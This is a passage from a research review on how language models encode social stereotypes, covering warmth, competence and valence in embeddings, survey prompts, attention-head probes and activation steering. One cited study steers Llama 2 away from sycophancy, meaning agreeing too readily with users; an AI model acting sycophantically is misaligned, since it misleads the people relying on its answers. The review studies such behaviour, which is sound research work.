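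The words' scores on the axes correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The researchers then tested whether scales that are correlated in people's ratings are also correlated in the models. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for example. For Gemma-3-12B, they calculated the correlation between every pair of scales across the 301 words and compared the results with the survey's. The two sets of correlations matched well, with a correlation of 0.82.

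The choice of words doesn't seem to explain that match, because the figure was still 0.73 with the model's whole vocabulary. Comparing the survey with the cosines between the axes, which don't depend on the rated words, gave 0.76. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, much higher than two random directions would give.

The first three principal components of the words' scores, which together explained about half of the variance, resembled Osgood's dimensions. In every Gemma model, the first component was evaluation, most closely tied to the bad–good scale. In the survey of people, the second was close to potency and ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army". In the models, it ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy" and "charming", and its main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury. The researchers call this component "vibrancy".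 The third was roughly activity in both the survey and the models.

Valence was the most consistent dimension, and competence did not appear as a separate component. The mixed stereotypes of the rich and of older people differ mainly in potency, so a researcher who kept only the models' three leading components might lose much of the difference between them.

### Whitening and the overlap between scales

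Engineers who want to change one concept at a time might want to remove the overlap between axes. One way is whitening, which multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors for the whole vocabulary. Afterwards, the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

If warmth and competence each have a variance of 1 across words and their correlation is 0.5, valence has a variance of 1.5 and the contrast between competence and warmth has a variance of 0.5. Whitening divides each by its standard deviation, which shrinks differences in valence by 18% and stretches differences on the contrast by 41%. Both would then have a variance of 1, so valence would no longer account for more of the variance than the contrast does.

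When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation between the words' scores and people's ratings fell by about 20%. They take this as a sign that the overlap between qualities such as kindness and softness is part of what the words mean, because people's judgements of these qualities also overlap. That is plausible, but whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary. Some of those directions may be mostly noise, which would also lower the correlation.

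### Moving a word along one scale

Correlations with a survey do not show that a model uses these directions, so Kozlowski and colleagues also edited the embeddings. They moved a word's vector along one axis by 35% of the vector's length and restored its original length. They then asked the model whether it associated the word more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel", and measured the change in the probability of each answer. They averaged the changes over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options.

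As in the "winter" example, an edit on one scale also changed the model's answers on another, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' axes. This spillover was strongest in the one-billion-parameter model, but it was also clear in the two larger Gemma models.

Simple geometry predicts the pattern at the input. If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word by 0.35 of its length along one also moves it by 0.35 × 0.3, or about a tenth of its length, along the other. Because the model's answer need not follow this pattern after many layers of processing, the experiment shows that the models use a word's position on these axes. If group names behave the same way, moving "grandfather" toward higher competence will also change the model's kindness rating for grandfathers, unless the competence and kindness axes are perpendicular.

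The rule seems to work much less well outside word ratings. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and caution, and measured the effect on 67 behaviours in the models' written responses. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and its best variant explained 23%. When two behaviours reliably affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Cosine cannot predict this difference because it has the same value whichever of the two behaviours is steered.

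Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word and asked about that word, while Ong and colleagues changed whole responses and did not study stereotypes. A large cosine between two stereotype axes is therefore a good reason to expect spillover in how a model rates a group, but weaker evidence of what the model will write about the group at length.

### Chosen axes, ordinary words and the input layer

The results depend on which 28 scales the researchers chose, because PCA can only find patterns among the scales it is given. If ten of the scales were near-synonyms of good–bad and the rest were unrelated, the first component would explain 10/28, or 36%, of the variance and would look like evaluation, whatever else the embeddings contained. Kozlowski and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping scales that nearly duplicated others. But they also dropped liberal–conservative because people's ratings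 on it varied too much, so the "beliefs" dimension that Koch and colleagues found in people's maps of groups had little chance of appearing. The 28 scales can also span at most 28 dimensions of a space with more than 1,000, so the results do not show that evaluation, vibrancy and activity are the main axes of the embeddings as a whole.

Most of the rated words, such as "tornado", "chair" and "puppies", are not social groups either. A scale from bland to savoury probably separates foods better than nationalities. As the previous section showed, changing the list of groups can change the first component, and replacing objects with groups could change it even more.

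*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared static word vectors with a survey that asked 247 Americans about 57 identities, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug", on 17 dimensions. The vectors and survey answers agreed well on average, but much better for gender than for race. Agreement depended more on which dimension was measured than on how it was measured. The vectors reliably reflected an individual belief only when it was extreme and widely shared. Word vectors may therefore miss weaker associations that also matter, making a few strong ones look like the whole structure.

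The last limit is that the embedding matrix is only a model's input layer. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the analysis in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using all 360 words and 32 scales. It applied PCA to the words' scores, as before, and also to the axes themselves.

| What the researchers analysed | Share of the first three components | Share if the axes were unrelated |
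|---|---|---|
| Words' scores on 28 axes, Gemma 3 embedding matrices | 40–55% | 11% |
| Words' scores on 32 axes, Llama 3 middle layers | More than 70% | 9% |
| The 32 axes themselves, Llama 3.2 3B | More than 45% | 9% |
| The 32 axes themselves, Llama 3.1 70B | More than 33% | 9% |

The structure clearly persists beyond the input layer. It looks more compact when measured from the words' scores than from the axes alone, because the scores reflect how the chosen words vary as well as the angles between the axes. In the 70B model, up to two-thirds of the variation among the axes lies outside the first three components.

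The first component again matched the survey's evaluation dimension. The second and third components did not individually match the survey's other two dimensions, but the three components together spanned nearly the same subspace as the survey's three dimensions. The results from the middle layers therefore support a shared low-dimensional space with valence as its clearest direction, but they do not establish which other axes best describe it.

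Spillover was again proportional to the cosine, and it was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model. The intended effects of steering were also about ten times weaker in the 70B model, so Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute its smaller spillover mainly to greater resistance to steering rather than to greater separation between its scales.

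## Evidence from models' answers about social groups

The simplest way for researchers to learn which stereotypes a model has absorbed is to ask it the questions that psychologists ask people, then look for structure in its ratings or descriptions. This method works even when a company keeps the model's activations private, and it measures the kind of text that users read.

### Giving models the survey

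Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023), in *STEREOMAP*, repeated the American surveys behind the stereotype content model with three early language models: text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and Bard from Google. Their prompts closely followed the wording psychologists had used with people, and asked the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how society views a group on traits such as "sincere" and "capable". They ran the prompts ten times, averaged the ratings for each group and sorted the groups into five clusters.

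The mixed stereotypes mostly reappeared. GPT-3.5 and Bard both put Asians, Jews and the rich in a cluster with more competence than warmth. All three models put older people in a cluster with more warmth than competence. In GPT-3.5, that cluster averaged 3.73 for warmth, the same as in the human survey, but 3.03 for competence, higher than the survey's 2.28. Every model put homeless people in the lowest cluster. Some placements were odd. For example, on a longer version of the prompt, text-davinci-003 gave housewives the maximum score for wealth, the same as the rich.

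These results rule out a pure halo effect, but they don't show how close the answers are to a single axis. The table gives the correlation r between warmth and competence, estimated in the same way as for the human surveys, using the 24 groups from the psychologists' second survey.

| Who answered | Estimated r | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| American students | 0.38 | 69% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.80 | 90% |
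| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Bard | −0.20 | 60% |

These estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, and Bard's leaves out White people and welfare recipients because it has no cluster for them, but the differences are large. The two OpenAI models' answers were closer to a single good–bad scale than people's answers were, and Bard's were further from one. So the claim that models reproduce warmth and competence can be true of all three models even though their answers differ considerably in how close they are to a single scale.

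The choice of groups matters here too. Di, Yang and colleagues (*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, 2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on four warmth traits and four competence traits. Warmth and competence were negatively correlated in most of the models. In those models, the first principal component would be competence minus warmth, as it was for the European nations. Richer regions tended to score higher on competence, which fits the link between status and competence in the human surveys.

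### Letting models choose the words

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) let models name traits freely rather than rate groups on traits fixed in advance. They asked for 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would associate with a group. They used 1,366 terms for 87 social categories; for example, "wealthy" and "millionaire" both stood for the rich. Their main model was ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and they repeated much of the analysis with Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B.

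ChatGPT's answers contained 5,871 different words and phrases. The researchers turned each one into a vector with a separate language model, SBERT, and grouped those with similar vectors. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 60. Six measures of fit were best with 2 clusters and five with 59, and the researchers chose 59 to preserve more detail. Two of the 59 clusters grouped words by spelling, such as those beginning with "un", and nine had mixed content. Most of the others matched topics from earlier research on people's stereotypes.

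The researchers then used dictionaries with over 15,700 terms to sort the answers into 14 dimensions. Four of these are the facets of warmth and competence: sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness. The others include status, beliefs, health, appearance, emotion and deviance (how unusual a group seems). The table shows how many answers each scheme covered.

| Model | All the dimensions | Warmth and competence only |
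|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 93.5% | About 54% |
| Mixtral | 88.4% | About 54% |
| Llama 3 | 94.3% | 63% |

Warmth and competence are the largest topics, but an audit limited to them would miss well over a third of the content of these models' answers about groups. The models' mix of topics was very similar to people's, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 across dimensions between each dimension's share of the models' answers and its share of people's answers. How positive the answers were on each dimension matched much less closely, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.27.

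However, as with named axes, the 14 topics may not be 14 independent dimensions. Health and status, for example, would form a single direction if the groups with many words about illness also had many words about poverty. Coverage measures how much of the vocabulary a list of topics accounts for, so PCA on the groups' scores would be a better way to count directions. The cluster analysis doesn't settle the number either, since some measures of fit were best at 2 clusters and others at a number just below the highest tested.

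Nicolas and Caliskan also tested whether the extra dimensions help predict a model's overall evaluation of a group. They asked each model to rate from 1 to 5 how positively American society views the group, and tried to predict the rating from the words the model had listed. A baseline that used only how positive those words were explained 24% of the variance in ChatGPT's ratings, 27.5% in Mixtral's and 28.9% in Llama 3's. Adding the dimensions raised these figures to 52.6%, 42.6% and 34.3%.

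This is decent evidence against reducing stereotypes to valence, at least for ChatGPT and Mixtral. It is weaker evidence that we need more than warmth and competence, because the baseline left those out as well. In ChatGPT, morality, which is part of warmth, correlated most closely with the overall evaluation. Comparing all the dimensions against a baseline of warmth and competence would have been more informative. The overall evaluation, which the paper calls "internal", is another answer to a prompt, so the result doesn't show how activations represent the groups.

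### How competent a group is said to be, and how often competence comes up

Two groups can get the same warmth and competence ratings and still have different stereotypes. Americans rate both nurses and doctors as very warm and very competent. But when people describe the two groups in their own words, they mostly mention the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, measured both properties in models' answers. Direction is how high or low a group scores on a dimension, counting only the words about that dimension. Representativeness is the share of all the words that concern the dimension, whether they are flattering or not. If a list has n words, of which n⁺ describe high competence and n⁻ describe low competence, then

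direction = (n⁺ − n⁻)/(n⁺ + n⁻)

representativeness = (n⁺ + n⁻)/n

Suppose a model lists ten words for nurses. Six describe high warmth, two describe high competence and two concern something else. For doctors, it lists two words for high warmth, six for high competence and two for something else.

| Group | Warmth direction | Warmth representativeness | Competence direction | Competence representativeness |
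|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Doctors | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

An audit of direction alone would find no difference between the groups. Similarly, in the longer version of the survey by Jeoung and colleagues, nurses and doctors fell in the same cluster in all three models, but the keywords for nurses emphasized morality more than ability.

In ChatGPT's answers, direction explained only 5.1% of the variance in representativeness for warmth and 6.3% for competence, even allowing for a curved relationship. For example, ChatGPT described engineers and musicians as similarly competent, but more of its words for engineers concerned competence. It described men and women as similarly warm, but warmth came up more often for women. In practice, a model that writes references could praise every woman, but mostly for her kindness, while praising men for their ability.

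The result was less clear-cut for surnames. When the researchers used Asian, Hispanic and White surnames instead of group labels, direction explained 36.6% of the variance in representativeness for warmth and 26.5% for competence in ChatGPT. But surnames with similar directions could still differ in representativeness. Hispanic and White surnames scored 0.93 and 0.88 on competence direction, while competence accounted for 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% for White ones.

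Representativeness also affects how well direction predicts ChatGPT's overall evaluation of a group. The direction of competence reliably predicted the evaluation when competence came up often for the group, but not when it rarely came up. The two directions together explained 14.1% of the variance in the evaluations. Adding representativeness raised this to 20.3%, and including its interaction with direction raised it to 31.6%.

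That interaction makes sense if an evaluation depends on the balance of all the words. Multiplying direction by representativeness gives (n⁺ − n⁻)/n, the net share of flattering words about a dimension. On this measure, nurses score 0.6 for warmth and 0.2 for competence, while doctors score 0.2 and 0.6, so two dimensions can tell them apart. The usual scores miss this difference because they discard how often a topic comes up. A method that corrects only direction could therefore leave this bias in place, and Nicolas and Caliskan recommend testing for it explicitly.

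### Different errors on different dimensions

If stereotypes lay on a single axis in both people and models, a model should match people about equally well on warmth and competence. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) examined the two dimensions separately by asking 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 2) how society views women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people.

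The models' rankings of the groups correlated strongly with people's rankings on competence but only moderately on warmth. People, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 all rated women the warmest and men the most competent, which a valence axis can't explain. Other differences did look like valence, since heterosexual people often scored well on both dimensions and nonbinary people often scored badly on both. With only seven groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the difference between the strong and moderate correlations is uncertain. Di and colleagues found a similar gap with six models and 34 regions. The models' rank correlations with one another ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 for competence but fell as low as 0.59 for warmth.

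Gemini was the exception among the models Ostrow and Lopez tested. Its warmth and competence ratings were nearly opposites. When it chose one word for a group or listed five, it leaned heavily towards either warmth or competence, and the dimension it favoured for nonbinary, bisexual and heterosexual people changed with the task. These answers look more like an effect of the prompt than a stable representation of the groups.

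The researchers also asked the models for descriptions and stories. The differences in competence were similar to those in the survey, but some of the clearest stereotypes were about neither warmth nor competence. Stories about nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians often focused on discrimination and struggle, and a character in such a story can be there mainly to suffer even when portrayed as warm and competent.

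*MIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a word association test instead of direct questions about society. A model sees ten words and the labels of two groups, one that the researchers class as advantaged and one as disadvantaged, and assigns each word to one of the groups. Five words are at the high end of competence, sociability or morality, and five are at the low end. The bias score is the share of the advantaged group's words that are from the high end, plus the share of the disadvantaged group's words that are from the low end, minus 1. If a model gives the advantaged group four high words and one low word, and the other group the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. If it gives the advantaged group all the low words and the other group all the high words, the score is −1.

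The scores differed in both sign and size across dimensions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 0.320 on sociability and −0.246 on competence, meaning it tended to give words for sociability to the advantaged groups and words for competence to the disadvantaged ones. Its morality score of 0.085 was not reliably different from zero. Seven of the eight models had reliably positive sociability scores, but their competence scores were mostly close to zero. Averaging the three dimensions would have hidden these differences.

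The test counts women as the advantaged group when it compares them with men, so the stereotype that women are more sociable gives a positive score and the stereotype that men are more competent gives a negative one. Averages can also hide opposite biases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average competence score was −0.006, but the standard deviation was 0.933 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most scores must have been near one of the extremes to produce that spread, so the model was often strongly biased, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. The number of usable answers for each dimension ranged from 17 to 1,482 out of 1,500. DeepSeek-R1's scores are based on fewer than 200 answers each, and the answers it failed to give may have been different.

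### What answers cannot settle

Like the human surveys, prompts that ask only about warmth and competence cannot reveal a third dimension. Open-ended questions help, but researchers still sort the answers with dictionaries built around dimensions they already know. Ostrow and Lopez found only 45% of the distinct words in the answers to their open-ended question in the dictionary categories for warmth and competence, and had to assign others by comparing word vectors.

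Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid offensive output, also changes the answers. ChatGPT and Mixtral listed words that were positive on average, while a version of Llama 3 without chatbot training listed words that were about neutral. In the survey by Ostrow and Lopez, people's ratings ranged from about 2 to 4, but the models' ratings stayed between 3 and 4. Compressing every rating equally would not change the correlation between warmth and competence, but refusals can. Bard almost never answered questions about poor Black people, and ChatGPT returned only warnings for terms in the "Black" category, so Nicolas and Caliskan had to drop that category. Removing even one group can change the first component, as the survey evidence showed.

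Forced choices avoid some of this caution, and SCoUT also asks models to compare groups in pairs. Di and colleagues had each model choose between two candidates who differed only in home region, for tasks such as university admission. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest regional differences in its ratings but was among the two with the largest in its choices. In all three education tasks, the standard deviation of its selection rates across regions was 0.30, which is the value expected if it ranked the 34 regions in a fixed order and always chose the higher one. Because a model can choose the same region every time on the basis of a slight preference, this shows how consistent the preferences are but not how strong.

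Even a perfect map of a model's answers would not show how its activations are arranged. A model could store a separate description of each group and still produce ratings that fit two dimensions, because the descriptions in its training data fit them. It may also have learned from published accounts of the surveys. Activations can also contain information that doesn't appear in the answers.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small models write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and lazy", and then asked each model for its impression of the user. When they phrased the question as coming from the user, the answers on warmth were right only 48 to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing, because the models strongly favoured "warm" and "competent". Asking about the author in the third person raised accuracy to between 62 and 81%. Linear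 probes on the models' activations reached 80 to 90%.

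## Evidence from activations: warmth and competence inside models

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't show up in its answers, as the questions about users in the previous section showed. Researchers have therefore looked for warmth and competence in the activations while a model processes the names of social groups, plays characters with particular traits or reads messages from users. The work on social groups is most directly relevant to stereotypes, but the work on traits and users gives more evidence about how separate the two dimensions are.

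### Turning a model's choices into scores

To look for warmth and competence inside a model, Wu and colleagues first needed to score each of their 98 groups on both dimensions. Direct ratings, as in STEREOMAP, were too coarse, because over a third of the groups received the same warmth score. So they showed a model two groups at a time and asked which was warmer and, separately, which was more competent. They collected ten answers for each pair, with the groups presented in both orders.

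They turned these choices into scores with a formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It gives each group i a position uᵢ on the scale and an amount of noise σᵢ, and predicts how often group i will win a comparison with group j:

P(i beats j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose teachers are at 1 on warmth, lawyers are at 0, and both have a noise of 1. The formula predicts that the model will pick teachers Φ(0.71) = 76% of the time. If both noises are only 0.5, it predicts 92%. Wu and colleagues chose the positions and noise levels that made the model's actual choices most likely, then rescaled the positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

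The scores predicted 95.8% of Llama 3.1 70B's warmth choices and 95.4% of its competence choices in comparisons that were not used to fit the scores. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 68.8% and 74.7%, but they rose to 84.4% and 87.8% when the prompt asked the model to reason first. With such prompts, different models also ranked the groups similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence.

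High accuracy means that a model's choices about warmth fit a single ranking, and so do its choices about competence. The two rankings could still be nearly the same, because a model that judged every group by valence alone would also choose consistently on both.

The positions of particular groups are better evidence of two dimensions. In Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers studied most closely, CEOs and lawyers were competent but cold, while housekeepers and southerners were warm but less competent. Llama's ratings of pity, envy, contempt and admiration were also each highest for the cluster that the stereotype content model predicts. These ratings matched the predictions slightly better than the American students' ratings did. The number of clusters is not evidence, because the researchers set the algorithm to find four.

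### Reading the scores from attention heads

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.3 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in total, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. Wu and colleagues gave the model a neutral prompt containing a group's name and a short description of warmth or competence, and averaged each head's output over the prompt.

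For every head, they then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe that predicts a number rather than a category. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (u_g − w·h_g − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here u_g is the score of group g, h_g is the head's output for that group, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The best head for warmth made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the warmth scores, and the best head for competence reached 0.90. The top 1% of heads averaged 0.73 for warmth and 0.79 for competence. Most of the strong heads were in the upper-middle layers.

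These figures are stronger evidence if the probes were predicting scores for groups they weren't trained on. The paper describes held-out comparisons for the choices but no held-out groups for the probes. A probe with 128 weights and no regularization penalty can reproduce any 98 scores exactly, even when its inputs are random numbers.

A penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The penalty was probably strong, because the predicted scores of the ten highest and ten lowest groups differed by only about 0.1 on each dimension, while their real scores must have differed by about 3. Even so, a head whose 128 outputs were independent noise would give predictions that correlate at about 0.75 with the scores used to fit them. Real outputs are correlated with one another, which makes noise harder to fit, so the true chance level is lower. But it could still be high enough to account for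 a good part of the reported correlations.

If the researchers did test the probes on new groups, the results are much stronger. Picking the best of 5,120 heads would still inflate the correlations. Across 98 groups, a chance correlation is typically about 0.1 in size, and the largest of 5,120 independent ones would be about 0.37, which is still far below 0.83 and 0.90.

A separate test avoids much of this uncertainty. Wu and colleagues applied the probes to descriptive words that were not used to fit them. They put each word into a sentence such as "The person is known as friendly by others" and averaged the predictions of the 20 best heads. Words that people rate as warm scored higher than words they rate as cold, and the same was true for competence. The table shows the difference in predicted score between the highest and lowest items, with ten groups or 25 words at each end.

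| Dimension | Gap between groups | Gap between words | Word gap as a share of group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.087 | 0.081 | 93% |
| Competence | 0.125 | 0.038 | 30% |

The warmth probes transferred almost fully from groups to words, but the competence probes lost most of their gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that texts often mention a group's status alongside its competence, so models learn competence largely as a fact about groups, whereas they learn warmth from openly friendly or hostile descriptions. This fits the link between status and competence in the human surveys. The competence probes may therefore have learned to detect high-status jobs more than ability.

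The warmth probes may be detecting valence rather than warmth. Most warm words are compliments and most cold words are insults, so a valence probe would pass the same test. Scoring the competence words with the warmth probes, and the warmth words with the competence probes, would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports only how each set of probes scores its own words.

The prompts also make it less clear that the model has a fixed axis for each dimension. Each prompt described the dimension being tested, so the heads may have computed an answer about warmth that the model would not compute when it merely processes text about a group. The two probes for each head were also fitted to activations from different prompts. The results therefore suggest that a model can produce separate scores for warmth and competence when a prompt describes them, which is a weaker claim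 than that every mention of a group has a position on both axes.

### Steering reviews of professors

To test whether the heads affect what the model writes, Wu and colleagues added a multiple α of each probe's weights to the output of the chosen heads:

x′ = x + αw

In a story about a CEO meeting a stranger, steering warmth at α = −50 produced a cautious CEO, and steering it at +50 produced a friendly one who offered help. Steering competence changed an intern's research talk from hesitant to confident. These are single examples, and the researchers systematically measured only warmth steering.

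For that test, the model wrote reviews of professors from eight groups defined by race and gender. The researchers scored the reviews with a classifier from *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), by Wan and Chang. The classifier labels social or service-oriented language "communal" and language about achievement "agentic". A higher score means more communal language.

| Professors reviewed | Strength −30 | Unsteered | Strength +30 |
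|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 36.4 | 61.3 | 90.8 |
| White women | 42.4 | 62.3 | 91.9 |
| Black men | 43.3 | 63.3 | 76.8 |
| Black women | 39.4 | 58.5 | 83.8 |
| Hispanic men | 57.0 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| Hispanic women | 30.9 | 56.3 | 81.8 |
| Asian men | 34.2 | 61.0 | 91.8 |
| Asian women | 41.9 | 52.3 | 88.4 |
| Average | 40.4 | 57.5 | 86.7 |

The average moved in the intended direction at both strengths, as did 15 of the 16 changes in individual groups. The exception was Hispanic men, whose score rose by almost 8 points when it was meant to fall. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce opposite effects at opposite strengths, so the heads seem to influence communal language.

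The same vector affected the groups unequally, though. Without steering, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 14 points. At −30, it grew to 26. At +30, it was 15, but the order had changed, and Black men went from the most communal reviews to the least. Some of this may be noise, as the paper doesn't give the number of reviews behind each score. Still, an engineer who used this vector to make every review warmer could create new differences between groups.

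The classifier also can't show whether warmth moved separately from competence, because communal and agentic are the two ends of one scale. Suppose a review has six communal sentences and four about achievement, so its score, the percentage of communal sentences, is 60. The score rises to 80 if steering turns two of the achievement sentences into communal ones, or if the model keeps all four and adds ten communal sentences. The professor loses half of the praise for achievement in the first case and none in the second. Nicolas and Caliskan called this kind of difference representativeness, and the score may be a poor measure of whether the professor is portrayed as kind or unkind.

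Wu and colleagues don't report the angle between the warmth and competence directions or the effect of warmth steering on competence. Each head has its own 128-dimensional output, so measuring the angle would require comparing the two directions within one head or mapping both into the activation that all the heads in a layer contribute to. The effect on competence would be easier to measure, using a second classifier that scores ability on its own scale.

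Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues ran this kind of test on warmth and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). Llama 2 7B Chat answered multiple-choice questions, and the scores are the percentages of questions on which it preferred the warm or sycophantic answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
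| Away from sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Towards warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both together | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after separating the two directions | 51.5% | 42–43% |

Reducing sycophancy cut warmth by 35 points, but increasing warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, perhaps because sycophancy was already high. The researchers then changed the coordinates so that each vector would move only its own trait, which recovered some of the lost warmth, but far from all of it. The same test on warmth and competence would need to measure each vector's effect on both dimensions, because its effect on its own target doesn't show whether it also changes the other.

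### A map of 385 traits

Kozlowski and Boutyline found a valence axis when they analysed how models represent ordinary words. In a larger study of personality traits, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found axes closer to warmth and competence. They compared a model's activations with ratings from a public quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave.

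Using human ratings, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of traits was correlated across 2,000 characters. If people tend to rate the same characters as friendly and forgiving, those two traits are highly correlated.

To find a direction for each trait in the model, they told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to play a character known for the trait, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and asked what the character would do in a range of situations. They did the same for the opposite trait, and used another model to discard responses that didn't clearly express the intended trait. Then they averaged the activations at layer 20 for each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other. This produced 385 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

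The two sets of correlations matched closely across all 73,920 pairs of traits, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 after pairs of near-synonyms were removed. So traits that go together in people's impressions of characters also tend to have similar directions in the model.

PCA on the 385 directions gave a first component that explained 37% of the variance and separated traits such as knowledgeable from ignorant, diligent from lazy, and precise from vague. The second explained 22% and covered warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly and kind–cruel, but also joyful–miserable and positive–negative. The third explained less than 10%. Geng and colleagues interpret the first two components as competence and warmth, and note that they resemble the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan found in 1968.

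Two components therefore cover 59% of the variance, but it took 21 to reach 90%. Another summary is the participation ratio, which estimates how many components share the variance:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. If k components had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be k. For the 385 traits it is 5.16. Squaring gives large components the most weight, and the first two alone limit the ratio to about 5.4 however the remaining variance is spread, so the ratio tells us little about the many small components. The matches with human ratings don't depend only on the largest component, since the correlation with the human structure was still 0.61 after the researchers removed that component from every direction.

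PCA always returns perpendicular components, whatever the angle between the original directions, so the PCA does not show that warmth and competence are perpendicular inside the model. Testing that requires measuring the angle between the warm–cold direction itself and a direction such as knowledgeable–ignorant, which could be less than 90 degrees.

The way the researchers chose characters may also have contributed to the match with people. For each end of each scale, they used the five characters whom people had rated most extreme. Traits that are correlated in the human ratings would often share characters, and any activation pattern specific to a shared character would make the traits' directions more alike. Such sharing must have been common, because only 877 characters filled the 3,850 places. When the researchers used only the trait words, without any characters, the correlation fell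 from 0.78 to 0.64 on the same 220 traits, which is still a strong match.

The first component may partly reflect how a character talks. The activations come from text that the model wrote in character, and a knowledgeable character probably uses longer words and more careful sentences than an ignorant one. The scale from small to big vocabulary was among those most closely tied to the component. Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied their directions to quotations from 256 other characters. The profiles agreed moderately well with human ratings, with a median correlation of 0.33 across all the traits, but the directions seemed to pick up how someone talks as well as what they are like. For example, Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, whereas people see him as spontaneous.

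The component might also reflect how much a character resembles a chatbot. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built directions for 240 traits in three larger models. The first component ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to ones such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. They interpret it as similarity to the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play, which is hard to distinguish from an axis running from diligent and precise to lazy and vague. Lu and colleagues also analysed 275 roles, such as jester and consultant, and needed between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of the variance, depending on the model. Geng and colleagues tested only one model, so their two-dimensional result may fit other models less well.

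The map's biggest limitation for studying stereotypes is that it contains no social groups. Geng and colleagues deliberately removed scales for gender, age, nationality, occupation and religion. Their results support content axes for describing people, but don't show where a model places women, older people or the rich on those axes, or whether it uses the axes when it writes about them. They also did not try to change the model's output.

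### Impressions of the user

Deas and McKeown come closer to measuring whether warmth and competence are separate. They had models write messages from users with specified traits, then used probes to predict those traits from the messages. They combined 131 adjectives for warmth or coldness with 104 for competence or incompetence, which gave about 275,000 messages per model. In one message, a caring but unintelligent user asked for help with a new laptop in badly spelled English.

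The researchers trained separate sets of probes to predict warmth and competence, and tested them on messages held out from training. The best accuracy for competence was between 75 and 85%, depending on the model, slightly lower than for warmth. At most layers the probes did better than a classifier that only counted words, and they usually did best around the middle of the model or earlier. Human readers mostly agreed with the labels, though more for warmth than for competence. But each warmth adjective produced over 2,000 messages, and the researchers don't describe holding any adjectives out of training. The accuracies therefore show that the probes work on new messages, but may not show that they work on new traits.

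When Deas and McKeown applied the probes to 2,000 real user messages, the predictions for warmth and competence correlated at −0.12 to −0.27. If both probes had been measuring valence, the correlation would have been strongly positive. This is probably the clearest evidence in these studies that two directions can be read separately.

Two things limit what it says about the model. The training messages combined every warmth trait with every competence trait, so neither dimension could help predict the other, and the probes had to learn whatever distinguished them. Such a design can find a competence direction that is independent of warmth even if the two usually go together in ordinary text. And a correlation between predictions is not a cosine between directions. For probes with weights w and v, the correlation of their scores is

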